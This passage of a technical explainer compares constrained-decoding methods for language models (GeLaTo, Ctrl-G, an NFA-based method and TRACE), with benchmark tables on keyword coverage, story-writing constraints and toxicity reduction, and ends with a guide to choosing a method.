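When one position is left and "snow" is still missing, the second factor is 1 for "snow" and 0 for every other token, so the decoder has to write "snow". At earlier positions, the factor is 0 for any token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, so the decoder never picks such a token and at least one valid ending always remains. GeLaTo also fixes a maximum length and allows only end tokens after an end token, so a text that stops without its keywords has a probability of 0.

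This argument doesn't require the HMM to be accurate, only to give some probability to a valid text. A poor HMM lowers the quality of the sentence instead. If it overestimates how often "snow" will come up later, the decoder keeps delaying the word until it must be inserted at the end. Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU rose during training as the HMM approximated GPT-2 more closely.

The HMM has 4,096 hidden states and was trained on about eight million sentences generated by GPT-2. It doesn't need retraining when the keywords change. With several keywords, the calculation must track every combination that may still be missing, which is 32 combinations for five keywords but over a million for twenty.

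If the language model has already learned to use keywords from the prompt, multiplying by the second factor would count the requirement twice. In that case, GeLaTo instead takes a weighted geometric mean of the HMM's next-token distribution given the keywords and the language model's own, with a weight of 0.3 on the HMM. The table compares GeLaTo with A\*esque on CommonGen. The times are for four keywords, and GeLaTo uses a beam of 128.

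| Language model | Method | Coverage | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | SPICE | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no keyword training | A\*esque | 97.1 | 28.6 | 44.3 | 29.6 | 543 |
| GPT-2, no keyword training | GeLaTo | 100 | 29.0 | 43.8 | 30.3 | 98 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned with keywords | A\*esque | 97.8 | 28.2 | 43.6 | 30.8 | 10 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned with keywords | GeLaTo | 100 | 34.1 | 45.9 | 33.5 | 89 |

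Without keyword training, the quality scores are about equal. GeLaTo had a small advantage in this comparison because its GPT-2 had trained for one pass on the benchmark's sentences without their keywords, while Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 as released. With the fine-tuned model, GeLaTo leads by 5.9 BLEU points, a large margin. Human raters preferred it to unguided GPT-2 and to a trained predictor called NADO, but they did not compare it with A\*esque.

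Whether GeLaTo is faster than A\*esque depends on the language model. A\*esque is very slow when the model has had no keyword training, because it has to keep hundreds of thousands of candidates, but it is quick with the fine-tuned model. Reducing GeLaTo's beam to 16 cuts its time to about 22 seconds with either model.

### Rules beyond keywords

GeLaTo's algorithm handles only keywords. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) extends the calculation to any rule that a deterministic finite automaton can check. Such an automaton reads a text one token at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. An automaton that checks for the phrase "gets cold" needs three states: no part of the phrase matched, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. One that checks for exactly five words needs seven states, one for each count from zero to five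 and one for "too many". Developers can combine automata with "and", "or" and "not".

Their decoder, Ctrl-G, runs the same backward calculation as in the "snow" example, but for every pair of hidden state and automaton state. The time is proportional to n · m · h², where n is the length of the text, m the number of transitions in the automaton and h the number of hidden states. On CommonGen without keyword training, Ctrl-G also included every keyword. Its larger HMM, with 32,768 states, raised BLEU from GeLaTo's 29.0 to 31.5. FUDGE included all the keywords in only 47.0% of sentences, even with a fine-tuned model.

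The calculation also prevents the abrupt endings that come from only blocking invalid tokens. When asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", a decoder that only blocked tokens attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Zhang and colleagues then applied Ctrl-G to a seven-billion-parameter model and compared it with GPT-4 on story writing. The models had to continue a story or fill a gap in it, using given phrases and staying within a length range. Each row covers 100 stories, and human raters scored quality from 1 to 5.

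| Task | Model | Met both requirements | Quality | Met both, with quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the story | GPT-4 | 59% | 4.26 | 57% |
| Continue the story | Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.96 | 90% |
| Fill a gap | GPT-4 | 27% | 3.10 | 14% |
| Fill a gap | Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.59 | 82% |

Guaranteeing both requirements lowered Ctrl-G's rating by only 0.17, from the 4.13 it scored when continuing a story with no requirements. The comparison with GPT-4 is less fair. Each system wrote 128 versions per story and kept the most probable one. Using a program to check GPT-4's versions and keep one that passed would probably have raised its success rate a great deal. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

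Some short rules need very large deterministic automata. If the tenth token from the end must be a keyword, the automaton has to track which of the last ten tokens were keywords, which takes about 2¹⁰ states. A nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several possibilities at once, needs only about ten. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) uses nondeterministic automata and estimates the chance of success from weighted samples of possible endings.

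In a test of 500 such rules, their method met every one and took about 28 seconds per text. Ctrl-G finished fewer than half within a limit of 256 seconds. GPT-5.6 Luna, given only a prompt, met 61%. The estimates were within 0.3% of the exact HMM values wherever the researchers could compute those. Sun and Meel point out, though, that their error bound doesn't cover the difference between the HMM and the language model, so it doesn't show how natural the text will be.

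### From rules to soft attributes

An automaton can't check whether a text is toxic, so *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of a text's tokens to get its score. If insults have a weight of 0.1 and all other tokens have a weight of 1, a text with two insults scores 0.01.

An HMM allows the expected value of this product to be calculated exactly. If the HMM produces the insult 20% of the time in a hostile state, the average weight of a token there is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The calculation works backwards from the end as before, multiplying by this average each time the HMM passes through the hostile state. A weight of 0 forbids a word, and the expected product is then the chance that the word never appears.

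TRACE learns the weights from texts that a toxicity classifier has scored. It was tested by having GPT-2 continue 10,000 prompts 25 times each.

The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 25.4% to 2.6%, the same as with DPO, but without DPO's loss of variety in the text. Decoding took only 10% longer. Preparing the HMM took about 20 hours on one GPU, but after that, training for a new attribute takes about ten seconds.

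The same toxicity classifier was used for both training and evaluation, so the reduction may be partly due to overfitting to that classifier. In a test with Gemma-2B, scores from a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, also improved, from 4.39 to 4.69 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.65 for DPO.

A product of token weights ignores word order and context. "You are an idiot" and "an idiot you are" get the same score, and adding "not" multiplies the score by the same weight in any sentence. When Weng and colleagues measured how well different classifiers matched the toxicity scores, the product had an error (cross-entropy) of 0.386 and a neural network had 0.007. Toxicity depends heavily on word choice, which may explain why the method still works. Instructions for building a bomb can consist entirely of harmless words, so these results don't show that TRACE would make an assistant refuse a malicious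 request.

Attributes are easy to combine because multiplying their weights gives a new set of weights. Steering GPT-2 towards text that was both political and non-toxic raised political relevance from 0.17 to 0.34 and reduced toxicity about as much as steering against toxicity alone. In principle, the same calculation could include Ctrl-G's automaton by tracking pairs of states while applying the token weights. The decoder would then guarantee that the keywords appear and also discourage toxic wording, but neither paper tests this combination.

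### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on whether a program can check the requirement. If it can, and a failure would be serious, an HMM is the only one of these methods that guarantees success. A trained predictor suits a soft quality that stays the same over many requests, because it only has to be prepared once. Rollouts are useful when requirements change often or when no training data exist.

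| | Rollouts | Trained predictor | HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable requirements | anything a function can score | soft qualities such as helpfulness | keywords, word order and length; soft qualities that depend mainly on word choice |
| Needed in advance | a scoring function | labelled texts, preference pairs or scored rollouts for each requirement | millions of samples from the language model, once; then an automaton or token weights for each requirement |
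| Extra work while decoding | up to k · l trial tokens per token written | from a tiny network to one reward-model pass per candidate | small for token weights; grows with the size of the automaton |
| Guarantee | none in general; with greedy lookaheads to the end, a text that passes once keeps passing | none | every finished text meets the hard constraint; none for soft qualities |
| Main weakness | cost, and good continuations that the rollouts miss | errors on prefixes unlike the training data | awkward text where the HMM predicts the language model badly |
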